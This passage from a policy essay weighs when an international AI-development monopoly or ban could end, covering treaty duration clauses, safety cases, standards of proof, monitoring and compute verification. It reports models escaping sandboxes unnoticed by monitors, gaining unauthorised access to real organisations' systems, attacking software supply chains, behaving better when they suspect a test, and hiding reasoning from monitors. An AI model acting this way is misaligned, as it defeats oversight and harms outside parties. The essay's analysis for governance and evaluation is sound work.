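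Most Council members hold that the sanctions returned the next day. China and Russia disagree, and Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), they argue that the three European governments had no standing to trigger the procedure, so the resolution expired on 18 October as planned. Resolution 2231 cancels that expiry only if the old sanctions have already returned under the snapback. Whether the sanctions exist therefore depends on whether one notification was valid, and the governments have no agreed way to decide that.

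In practice, enforcement has suffered. According to Security Council Report, the committee that oversees the sanctions held no meetings between late September 2025 and early June 2026, although it considered 13 requests to release frozen assets. Members could not agree on a chair for 2026 or on the experts who were supposed to investigate violations. The experts' mandate was a renewable term, due to expire on 26 September 2026 (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Nine days before that date, eleven Security Council members voted to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

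Nine governments were enough to bring the sanctions back, by most members' reading, but eleven could not keep the monitors, because if the Council did nothing the sanctions would return and the monitoring would end. A consortium treaty with the same mismatch could leave the ban on outsiders in force with no working inspectorate, and honest members would then have to trust their rivals. If members do nothing, the ban and its inspectorate should either both continue or both end. The treaty should also specify who decides whether a notification is valid, and by when.

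Resolution 2231 also protected business contracts signed before sanctions returned, provided they had been consistent with the Iran nuclear deal. If companies got similar protection for models they had trained while frontier development was legal, those models would stay in use after the ban came back, and reinstating the ban would not fully reverse the effects of lifting it.

### No expiry date: the two versions of the MIRI draft

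*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has no expiry date. It bans dangerous development by everyone, but its clauses on duration could also govern a monopoly. MIRI, a research group that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction, argues that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they could still shorten later.

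The team intends the ban to end one day and suggests some conditions for lifting it. Alignment research might need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts might need to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. The world might also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. If that project were the only one allowed, a consortium's monopoly would replace the universal ban.

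These conditions are closer to the IAEA's overall conclusion about Iran than to its list of checkable steps. They appear only in the explanation of the plan, not in the duration clause, so even if the world met every one, the ban would continue until the parties changed the agreement.

The treaty's amendment rule differs between versions. In the version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article XIV requires every state party to accept an amendment. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but a single objection still blocks it. The version in MIRI's longer technical report, published in November 2025, requires only consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the same rule.

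Under the book's version, one small country could keep the ban in force against the wishes of everyone else, so the main risk is that the ban lasts too long. The report's version would let Washington and Beijing lift it over the objections of every other party. That makes it easier to end the ban when doing so is justified, but also easier to end it too early if both governments decide that the economic gains are worth the danger.

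Both versions also contain a less visible way out of the ban, because the technical body can change definitions and methods without a formal amendment. The book's version requires a majority of the Executive Council to approve these changes, while the report's version lets the Council veto them. According to MIRI's summary, this power covers the compute thresholds, so the Council could permit much larger training runs without changing the treaty's main text. Other parties might object that a large enough increase defeats the treaty's purpose and so needs an amendment. Both versions also provide for a review conference every three years, but neither gives the conference power to end the ban.

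Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, but withdrawing does not free it to build frontier AI. During those 12 months it must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. Afterwards, other states may still act against it, using force as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence. MIRI's team acknowledges that the disarmament requirement goes beyond any precedent it could readily find. It also notes that North Korea left the NPT to continue its weapons programme and that sanctions did not stop it.

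The book's *Article XV*, on withdrawal and duration, comes with two examples of treaties of unlimited duration that ended. In 1994 governments replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with an agreement that kept its rules and created the World Trade Organization. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. Under an unlimited term, members may keep a monopoly long after it stops being useful, and then end it suddenly because one of them has lost patience.

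### When is waiting worth it?

A simple calculation helps in choosing between these forms. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the monopoly could end in year 10, when there would still be a 30 per cent chance that alignment was unsolved. If it was unsolved, opening the field would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of opening in year 10 would therefore be 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 per cent. If five more years of research would halve the chance that alignment was unsolved, to 15 per cent, waiting until year 15 would lower the risk to 3 per cent.

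But the monopoly is itself a risk, because somebody might seize control of it or it might lose control of a system it had built. If these dangers add up to more than about 0.6 per cent a year, five years of them add more risk than the three percentage points that waiting removes. In general, the break-even annual risk is the risk that waiting removes divided by the number of years it takes.

| Invented assumptions | Risk of opening in year 10 | Risk of opening in year 15 | Waiting pays if the monopoly's own risk is below |
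|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6% | 3% | 0.6% a year |
| Opening without a solution is more dangerous (50%, not 20%) | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% a year |
| Opening without a solution is less dangerous (5%) | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.15% a year |
| Research is nearly stuck (30% falls only to 27%) | 6% | 5.4% | 0.12% a year |
| Alignment is probably solved by year 10 (10% chance that it is not) | 2% | 1% | 0.2% a year |

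When research is slow, as in the fourth row, extending the monopoly achieves little because research is not reducing the danger. People might still take the lack of progress as a reason to extend it. Members who want more time should have to explain what they expect to learn.

The monopoly's own risk matters just as much, and it depends heavily on how governments run the consortium. MacAskill and Hadshar's illustrative risks of autocracy are 20 per cent under one leader and 0.16 per cent under four, or 4 per cent and about 0.03 per cent a year over a five-year term. If an autocracy counts as a catastrophe, waiting is not worth the risk under one leader in any row of the table, but it is worth it under four leaders in every row, provided the consortium poses no other serious danger.

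Extending the consortium's term is probably most dangerous when nobody has solved alignment, which is also when an extension is supposed to help. A consortium that keeps building more capable systems is then more likely to lose control of one. An extension makes much more sense if the consortium pauses its riskiest work in the meantime.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits that competing developers might have provided, such as earlier medical treatments. If members judged each year without those benefits to be as bad as a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the limit in the first row would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent a year.

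If research keeps halving the remaining chance of failure, each extension is harder to justify than the last. Waiting from year 15 to year 20 would reduce the risk of opening from 3 to 1.5 per cent, which would be worthwhile only if the monopoly's own risk were below 0.3 per cent a year. If that risk is 0.4 per cent a year, members should extend once and then stop.

That pattern suggests a default that changes over time. At the first expiry date, the monopoly could continue unless members voted to end it, because an early mistake would be serious and another five years of research might help a great deal. At later dates, it could lapse unless members voted to extend it. Bad news about alignment could still justify another extension, but the members who wanted one would have to win a vote.

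## Judging whether alignment is solved well enough

The decision to extend or end the monopoly depends heavily on the chance that alignment is still unsolved. Before members can estimate that chance, they have to agree on what would count as a solution and how much evidence they need.

### Three meanings of "solved"

The claim that researchers have solved alignment could mean at least three things. They may have built one system that does what they intend. They may have a method that works for a class of systems, up to some level of capability. Or they may have a *transferable* method, which any competent developer could use with the same result.

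In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution using two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against the wishes of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means being able to get the main good things that superintelligent AI could provide, such as cures for diseases. By his definition, people have solved the problem if they achieve both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to do their most useful work.

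He distinguishes this from two other ways of staying safe. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, perhaps because they rely on narrower systems. They *handle* it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for certain tasks, such as mathematical research, or only in very restrictive environments. If a consortium had only handled the problem, its safety would depend on restrictions that a competitor would be tempted to remove. It might still appear to have solved the problem, because it would be using a superintelligence without accidents.

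Carlsmith's definition is deliberately modest. It doesn't require methods that work for the most powerful AI possible, take no more resources than careless development, or prevent loss of control forever. He even allows that one developer might solve the problem after less cautious developers already hold most of the power. He accepts this because the successful developer would at least have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems.

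This definition describes what one developer can achieve with its own systems. Meeting it might justify letting the consortium use its models more widely, but it would not show that anyone else could safely build their own.

### Why ending exclusivity needs a method others can use

The extra time and money a developer spends on safety is called the *alignment tax*. Carlsmith points out that the tax only has to be low enough to prevent a loss of control given the competition that exists. While exclusivity lasts, the consortium has no legal competitors, so it could spend years making each model safe. Once the ban ends, the same method might be too slow for a developer facing competition. Alignment could therefore stop being solved well enough when the monopoly ends, even if the technology hasn't changed.

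MAGIC could easily run into this difficulty. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to replace today's "black-box" models, whose internal workings nobody understands well, with designs that are safe from the start. They expect these designs to carry a "safety tax" and admit that they have little empirical evidence for them, and that none of the ones they mention can compete with black-box models that use more computing power. If MAGIC succeeded with one of these designs and the ban then ended, newcomers could overtake it by building black-box models with more computing power instead.

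A transferable method has to work for people with different staff, data and chips, without unwritten advice from its inventors. It also has to cost little and be hard to omit, either because models perform badly without it or because inspectors can tell when it is missing.

Omission is a serious problem even if almost every developer is careful. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance per year of skipping or botching an essential step. With twenty developers acting independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. To bring that down to 2 per cent, each developer's annual chance of a mistake would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

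Sharing the method can also be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues describe research that would get the same capability out of a smaller black box, making a system easier to constrain. Other developers could use the same techniques to make the largest existing models much more capable. Before publishing a method, the consortium would need to find out what someone could build with its efficiency gains but without its safeguards.

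A less demanding standard might be enough. Carlsmith notes that nearly all developers have an interest in keeping control of their own AI, so better information and shared techniques might make careless developers careful. That would help with developers who underestimate the danger because they don't know the evidence, but not with those who have seen the evidence and still think the danger is exaggerated.

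A consortium with one safe superintelligence might also use it to protect the world from careless outsiders. Carlsmith counts such protection among the "transition benefits" that matter most to him. But the consortium would have to keep its AI well ahead of everyone else's and retain the power to stop outsiders, and much of its monopoly would therefore outlast the ban.

How transferable the alignment method must be depends on the end state. If four licensed developers replace the monopoly, those four must be able to use the method under inspection, but if development is open, the method must stay safe when used by anyone who can get enough chips.

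### Building a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long asked operators for safety cases.

Suppose a developer wants to use a model for drug research inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. The *claim* might be that the model will not get out unnoticed. The *evidence* could be the results of tests in which researchers told the model to escape. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, perhaps because it shows that the model either cannot get out or will set off an alarm if it tries. The developer also lists *defeaters*, findings that would invalidate the argument, such as signs that the model deliberately did badly in those tests.

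The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, has run a similar test. It asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it actually made, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses the results, and the figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

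Several details make the result less alarming. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 per cent of all runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These findings rule out a safety case that relies on this monitor alone, though one that relies on a stronger sandbox could still hold.

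A safety case for lifting exclusivity would need to make the much broader claim that any developer who follows the published method can train models up to a stated capability level without a serious risk of losing control of them. This claim has five parts.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on the consortium's own models | Training records, behavioural tests, logs of internal use, readings of the models' internal activity | A model trained this way tries to subvert its developers |
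| It works for other developers | Outside teams train models under supervision, using only the written method | A team follows the method and still gets an unsafe model, or needs unwritten advice |
| It costs little | Pairs of similar models, trained with and without the method | The models without it are much cheaper or more capable |
| It is hard to omit | Expert attackers try to remove or fake the safeguards | They succeed cheaply and inspectors do not notice |
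| It works up to the stated capability level | Tests on a series of increasingly capable models | Safety gets worse as capability rises |

All five have to hold. A method that works perfectly for the consortium but doubles the cost of training would fail, however strong the evidence in the first row. Governments would also need to know whether the outside world was ready to enforce the method and cope with accidents, and someone other than the consortium would have to judge the case.

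Apollo Research, a company that tests models for *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), has proposed claims that would suit the first row. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer should be able to show four things before it continues frontier work: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during use inside the company, and that any reasoning about subversion would have been detected.

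These claims cover all of development, which is a considerable strength. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded testing itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports its case. Outsiders would therefore need supervision while training a model, because an inspection just before release would come too late.

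On the evidence available in December 2026, a consortium could not fill in even the first row. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI, states that "Alignment is not solved" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). In September, OpenAI said the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026).

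The members should agree on numerical thresholds for the defeaters before they see any results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety assessment of its newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold for biological weapons. He still thinks most of these decisions are good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low. But members of a consortium would have opposing interests in the answer, and would probably find it much harder to agree on a judgement made after the results are in.

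A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision people have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A consortium that had gone ten years without an accident could easily make the same mistake.

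### Four standards of proof

Proposals for a monopoly or a halt set very different standards for the evidence.

MAGIC's standard requires models to be "provably safe". Read strictly, that calls for a mathematical proof, and Hausenloy and colleagues list formal proofs among the problems for safety researchers. But they do not say what theorem the researchers should prove, and "safe" has no mathematical meaning until someone defines it. A strict reading might keep the monopoly in place forever, while a loose one could let the consortium call any sufficiently impressive set of tests a proof.

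In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a research programme for proving that an AI is safe. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, and a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable. They would then produce a proof, which others could check, that the AI meets the specification. The proof might be quantitative, for instance that the chance of a violation is below one in a million.

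This standard suits the end of a monopoly particularly well because an inspector could check an outsider's proof without trusting the outsider, and a rule that nobody may run an AI without a proof would make the safety work hard to skip. But the proof covers only the world as the developers have modelled it. They might model a chemical plant well, but modelling everything a general-purpose agent could affect by writing software and talking to people would be far harder. If the model left out something important, the AI could be dangerous even if the proof was correct.

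MIRI's researchers use a broader standard. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would halt frontier development until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. Any evidence that gave good grounds for confidence could count, including evidence from methods nobody has invented yet. Clean test results would presumably not satisfy them, because they say researchers have little understanding of how today's systems work and no robust way to control them. Honest experts could disagree about whether the same evidence met this standard. MIRI later suggested that alignment research should first have a record of solving problems over several years, which makes the standard somewhat easier to apply.

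The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Agreement among scientists would serve as the proof of safety. A treaty body could measure that agreement with a survey, but it would first have to decide whose opinions count, and scientists can agree and still be wrong. Public support matters, though not as evidence of safety, because some risk will remain whatever the evidence, and the public would bear it.

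A drafter could sensibly combine these standards. Quantitative guarantees are the best evidence where someone can credibly model the AI's surroundings, which will mostly be possible for narrow systems. For general agents, "justified confidence" is a more realistic aim, provided that a safety case with numerical defeaters sets out the basis for that confidence. A survey of independent scientists could then check whether the case had persuaded people who did not write it. The drafter would also have to require that outsiders can use the method, because "provably safe", "justified confidence" and scientific consensus could all apply only to the consortium's own models.

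### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system has the same small chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after *n* trials without a failure. After 3,000 such trials, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

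An upper bound of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks is weak reassurance for a heavily used system. At a million tasks a day, the system could still fail 1,000 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation that the testers sampled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after a misconfiguration connected supposedly sealed tests to the internet. Anthropic reports that it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. A much broader scan of about 481 million transcripts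 found the same four incidents, a rate of one in 120 million, and nothing else as serious.

The rate was far higher in a different test, run by AISI. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The models and the definitions of an incident differ, so these are not three measurements of one rate. But they show that failures can be extremely rare across all uses of a developer's models and still common in one setting, so three thousand clean trials in ordinary settings would be very little evidence of how a model behaves in that one.

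Ending exclusivity raises a further problem. To show that a method works for other developers, the consortium has to watch them use it, so each trial is a whole training effort rather than a single task. If twenty outside teams all produced safe models, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. This figure assumes the teams were independent, which they would not be if they all borrowed the same code. Nobody could run 3,000 frontier training efforts as an experiment, so the safety case also needs a convincing explanation of why the method works.

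A monopoly may make the evidence for ending it harder to collect. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do, but they want MAGIC's most sensitive systems isolated from the internet. That isolation makes sense for security, but it would leave the consortium with few records of ordinary use unless it released some models to the public or opened the field in stages.

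### When the model suspects a test

Everything so far assumes that a system behaves in trials as it would in real use. *Evaluation awareness*, an AI system's ability to tell that someone is testing it, undermines that assumption. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

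Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it passes all 3,000 trials but writes in 96 per cent of them that it suspects a test, only the other 120 are evidence of how it behaves when it has no suspicion. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 120, or 1 in 40. If it was suspicious in some of those 120 trials but didn't write it down, the bound is higher still. If it was suspicious in all of them, the trials put no limit on its failure rate in real use.

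AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, since a model can wonder about a test and then carry on as normal. A small experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, does change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five.

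Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 also found, from the model's internal activity, that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published almost nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

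It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with the same models in similar real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model about the evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

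This is partly reassuring, because tests that overstate the danger are a problem only if they delay a useful system. But it also means the scores depended on what the models thought the testers wanted, and a scheming model would have a strong reason to work that out and behave accordingly. If Hsu and Arnesen's results hold more generally, a safety case should include a direct comparison of the model's behavior in tests and in real use, which OpenAI has started to track.

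Outside developers would face the same difficulty. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American counterparts in a few months. The consortium could not assume that models from less experienced teams would be easier to test.

Evaluators can learn from bad test results even when they can't trust good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people through their software supply chain. In these simulations, the model often decided that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers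 advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes that nothing is real.

A treaty could adopt the same asymmetry. A failed test would count fully against lifting exclusivity, while a passed test would count in favor only to the extent that the consortium could show the model would have behaved the same way with no signs that it was being tested.

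### Reading the model's reasoning and internal activity

If behaviour can mislead, testers can try to find out how a model reached its decisions. The easiest way is to read its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. But this is becoming less informative as models become able to do more reasoning, and therefore more planning, without writing it down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

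Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. This counts against Apollo's claim that somebody would detect subversive reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires a long chain of reasoning.

The alternative is *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal activity. For years Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside its models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into readable text are making better progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based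 on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, which its members describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These tools can support fairly specific findings, such as that a model was thinking about a test when it made a particular choice. They have also helped Anthropic investigate what its models were "thinking" during real incidents. They cannot yet show that a model has *no* hidden goals, because researchers would have to be confident that they had missed nothing. A consortium could therefore use interpretability as one part of its safety case. If the treaty required a complete understanding of frontier models, the monopoly would last until researchers achieved it, and two of the leading teams in the field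 have just turned to other priorities.

### Combining imperfect evidence

People who want to end exclusivity can reply that no single kind of evidence has to be conclusive. Suppose three checks each miss 20 per cent of unsafe methods. If their errors are independent, only 0.8 per cent of unsafe methods (0.2³) will pass all three.

The three checks' errors might well have a common cause, though. Some models may recognise every test and behave well in all of them. If this causes half of each check's misses, each check still misses 20 per cent of unsafe methods, but an unsafe method now passes all three about 10 per cent of the time.

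Even then, the evidence is worth having. In the earlier calculation, a 30 per cent chance that alignment was unsolved meant a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe from opening the field. Suppose that a sound method always passes all three checks. A method's passing all three would then cut that risk to about 0.07 per cent if the checks were independent, and to about 0.8 per cent if half their errors had a common cause. The reply is therefore sound, but the benefit depends heavily on how independent the checks are.

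Using several testing organisations doesn't guarantee independent evidence, because the same model could fool three institutes that run similar behavioural tests. Training records are a better complement to those tests, because a model's later good behaviour cannot change what its developers rewarded it for. A model's internal activity is probably harder for it to manipulate than its words. Outside teams trying to use the alignment method would reveal mistakes that the consortium's own staff had learned to work around without noticing.

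Using AI reviewers requires particular care, because a reviewer might overlook bad behaviour that it would be inclined to excuse in itself. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial search had flagged, more than any human team could easily have read.

A monopoly makes this worse, because the strongest available reviewers would all come from the same developer and might share the same faults. The version of MAGIC with several laboratories would help if each trained its models separately, because the laboratories could test one another's work and provide more independent evidence than a single facility. Hausenloy and colleagues warn, though, that using several laboratories would make security and control harder.

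## Judging whether the world outside is ready

Even if the consortium's safety case succeeds, people can still use obedient AI systems to build weapons or seize power. Someone could also steal a well-behaved model's weights and retrain it to behave badly. The AI Futures Project expects that even if today's companies align their systems, a tiny group, or possibly one person, will control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

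Defences might also arrive too late. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that defenders might eventually secure all critical software, but that attackers could have capable AI systems first. An expiry clause therefore needs conditions about the outside world as well as about the models.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

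In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI development by their accuracy and verifiability. A condition is accurate if it captures the real danger, and verifiable if everyone can tell when the world has met it. More accurate conditions are usually less verifiable. Finke rates "progress in preparedness", which covers both safety research and society's resilience, as high on accuracy but medium on verifiability.

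A drafter can get some of both by testing a defence directly instead of asking experts to rate it. The table lists suggested indicators for five conditions, though members would still have to negotiate the numbers.

| Condition | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can find hidden training | Share of planted test facilities that they find within a set time, for each size of facility |
| Developers can protect model weights | Months for which hired attackers with a government's resources fail to steal a dummy model |
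| Societies can withstand AI-aided biological and cyber attacks | Days from the start of a simulated outbreak to its detection; days that hospitals and power grids take to repair a serious software flaw |
| National licensing works | Share of advanced AI chips in countries whose regulator can halt a training run, and the hours it takes to do so in an unannounced drill |
| Nobody can use advanced AI to take control | Largest share of frontier computing capacity under one government or company, and the number of independent parties who must approve its most dangerous uses |

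Counting accidents and attacks involving AI would be simpler. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But someone who wanted the monopoly to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A decade with few incidents under the ban would also be weak evidence about what people would do with the more capable systems that became legal afterwards.

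*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible American national programme, warns that developers cannot leave security until the end, because essential infrastructure takes years to build. Companies hoping for a licence would therefore have to invest in secure data centres while the ban was still in force, without knowing when they could use them for frontier training.

Cyber defence has to cover attacks that use models that are already public. Clark describes a proof-of-concept computer worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, that ran an open-weight language model on the machines it infected and used the model to plan further attacks. Protecting the consortium's weights would not stop a worm like this.

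Licensing depends on regulators who can refuse powerful developers. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators to have adequate independence from political decision-making, which a one-party state is unlikely to allow. An unannounced drill is a more modest test of whether the regulator can stop a run when it has to. Local officials can also be an obstacle. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

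### Can inspectors act in time?

Finding a violation is useful only if there is still time to do something about it. The central test is therefore:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of a violation until somebody discovers it. Response time runs from the discovery until other governments stop the violation or cancel out its advantage. Breakout time is how long the violator needs to reach the frontier, or a lower level of capability that would already be dangerous.

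Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations and that a state has hidden 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the state achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The training run would take about eight years. If inspectors needed six months to find the facility and governments needed two more to shut it down, they would have plenty of time. With 100,000 hidden chips, the run would take less than ten months, leaving them less than two months to spare. A violator that had to build its data centre first would need more time, but perhaps not much more, since the fastest frontier data centre Finke found was built in about four months.

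The six months for detection may be optimistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility must be to escape detection. Satellites can usually find one with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner is actively hiding the facility, inspectors cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public sources, though, and intelligence agencies may do better.

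Sales records help investigators trace AI chips, but they leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that investigators could probably trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Supporters of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, are more optimistic. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project estimates the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a covert effort using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence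 explosion.

But 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips. If each matched an H100, they could finish the training run in the example in about three months. The decade is longer because it is an estimate for an intelligence explosion, which would presumably take far more research and computing than one run with a known method. Which figure matters depends on how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous. The Plan A team is also unsure of its own figure, and says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it still has substantial uncertainty about covert projects.

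The time needed to respond to a cheat is easy to underestimate. Some proposals would build locks into chips to physically prevent uses that break the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a cheat could prepare in secret to disable its own locks. Once the others found out, they would have to work out how to unlock their own chips before they could catch up, and the cheat's lead would grow in the meantime.

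*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts the test into a mathematical model of two rival countries that both pause frontier development. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but it has fewer of these to absorb as the gap closes.

Even if both countries obey the rules, this window shrinks because they keep adding chips. If computing capacity doubles every six months, a follower that started cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started two years in would catch up in 5.7 months. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even if it started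 cheating as soon as the pause began. This is a concern for a licensed field, where developers would probably be much closer to one another than outsiders are to a monopoly.

Gan's figures are illustrative, but they show why deterrence is too weak a standard. In the main example, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating no more attractive than complying. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Members might accept those odds if a violation only shifted the balance of power, but not if it could cause a catastrophe.

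### Why a fixed compute threshold leaks

The worked example assumed that the dangerous model would always take 10^27 operations to train, but that number falls as algorithms improve.

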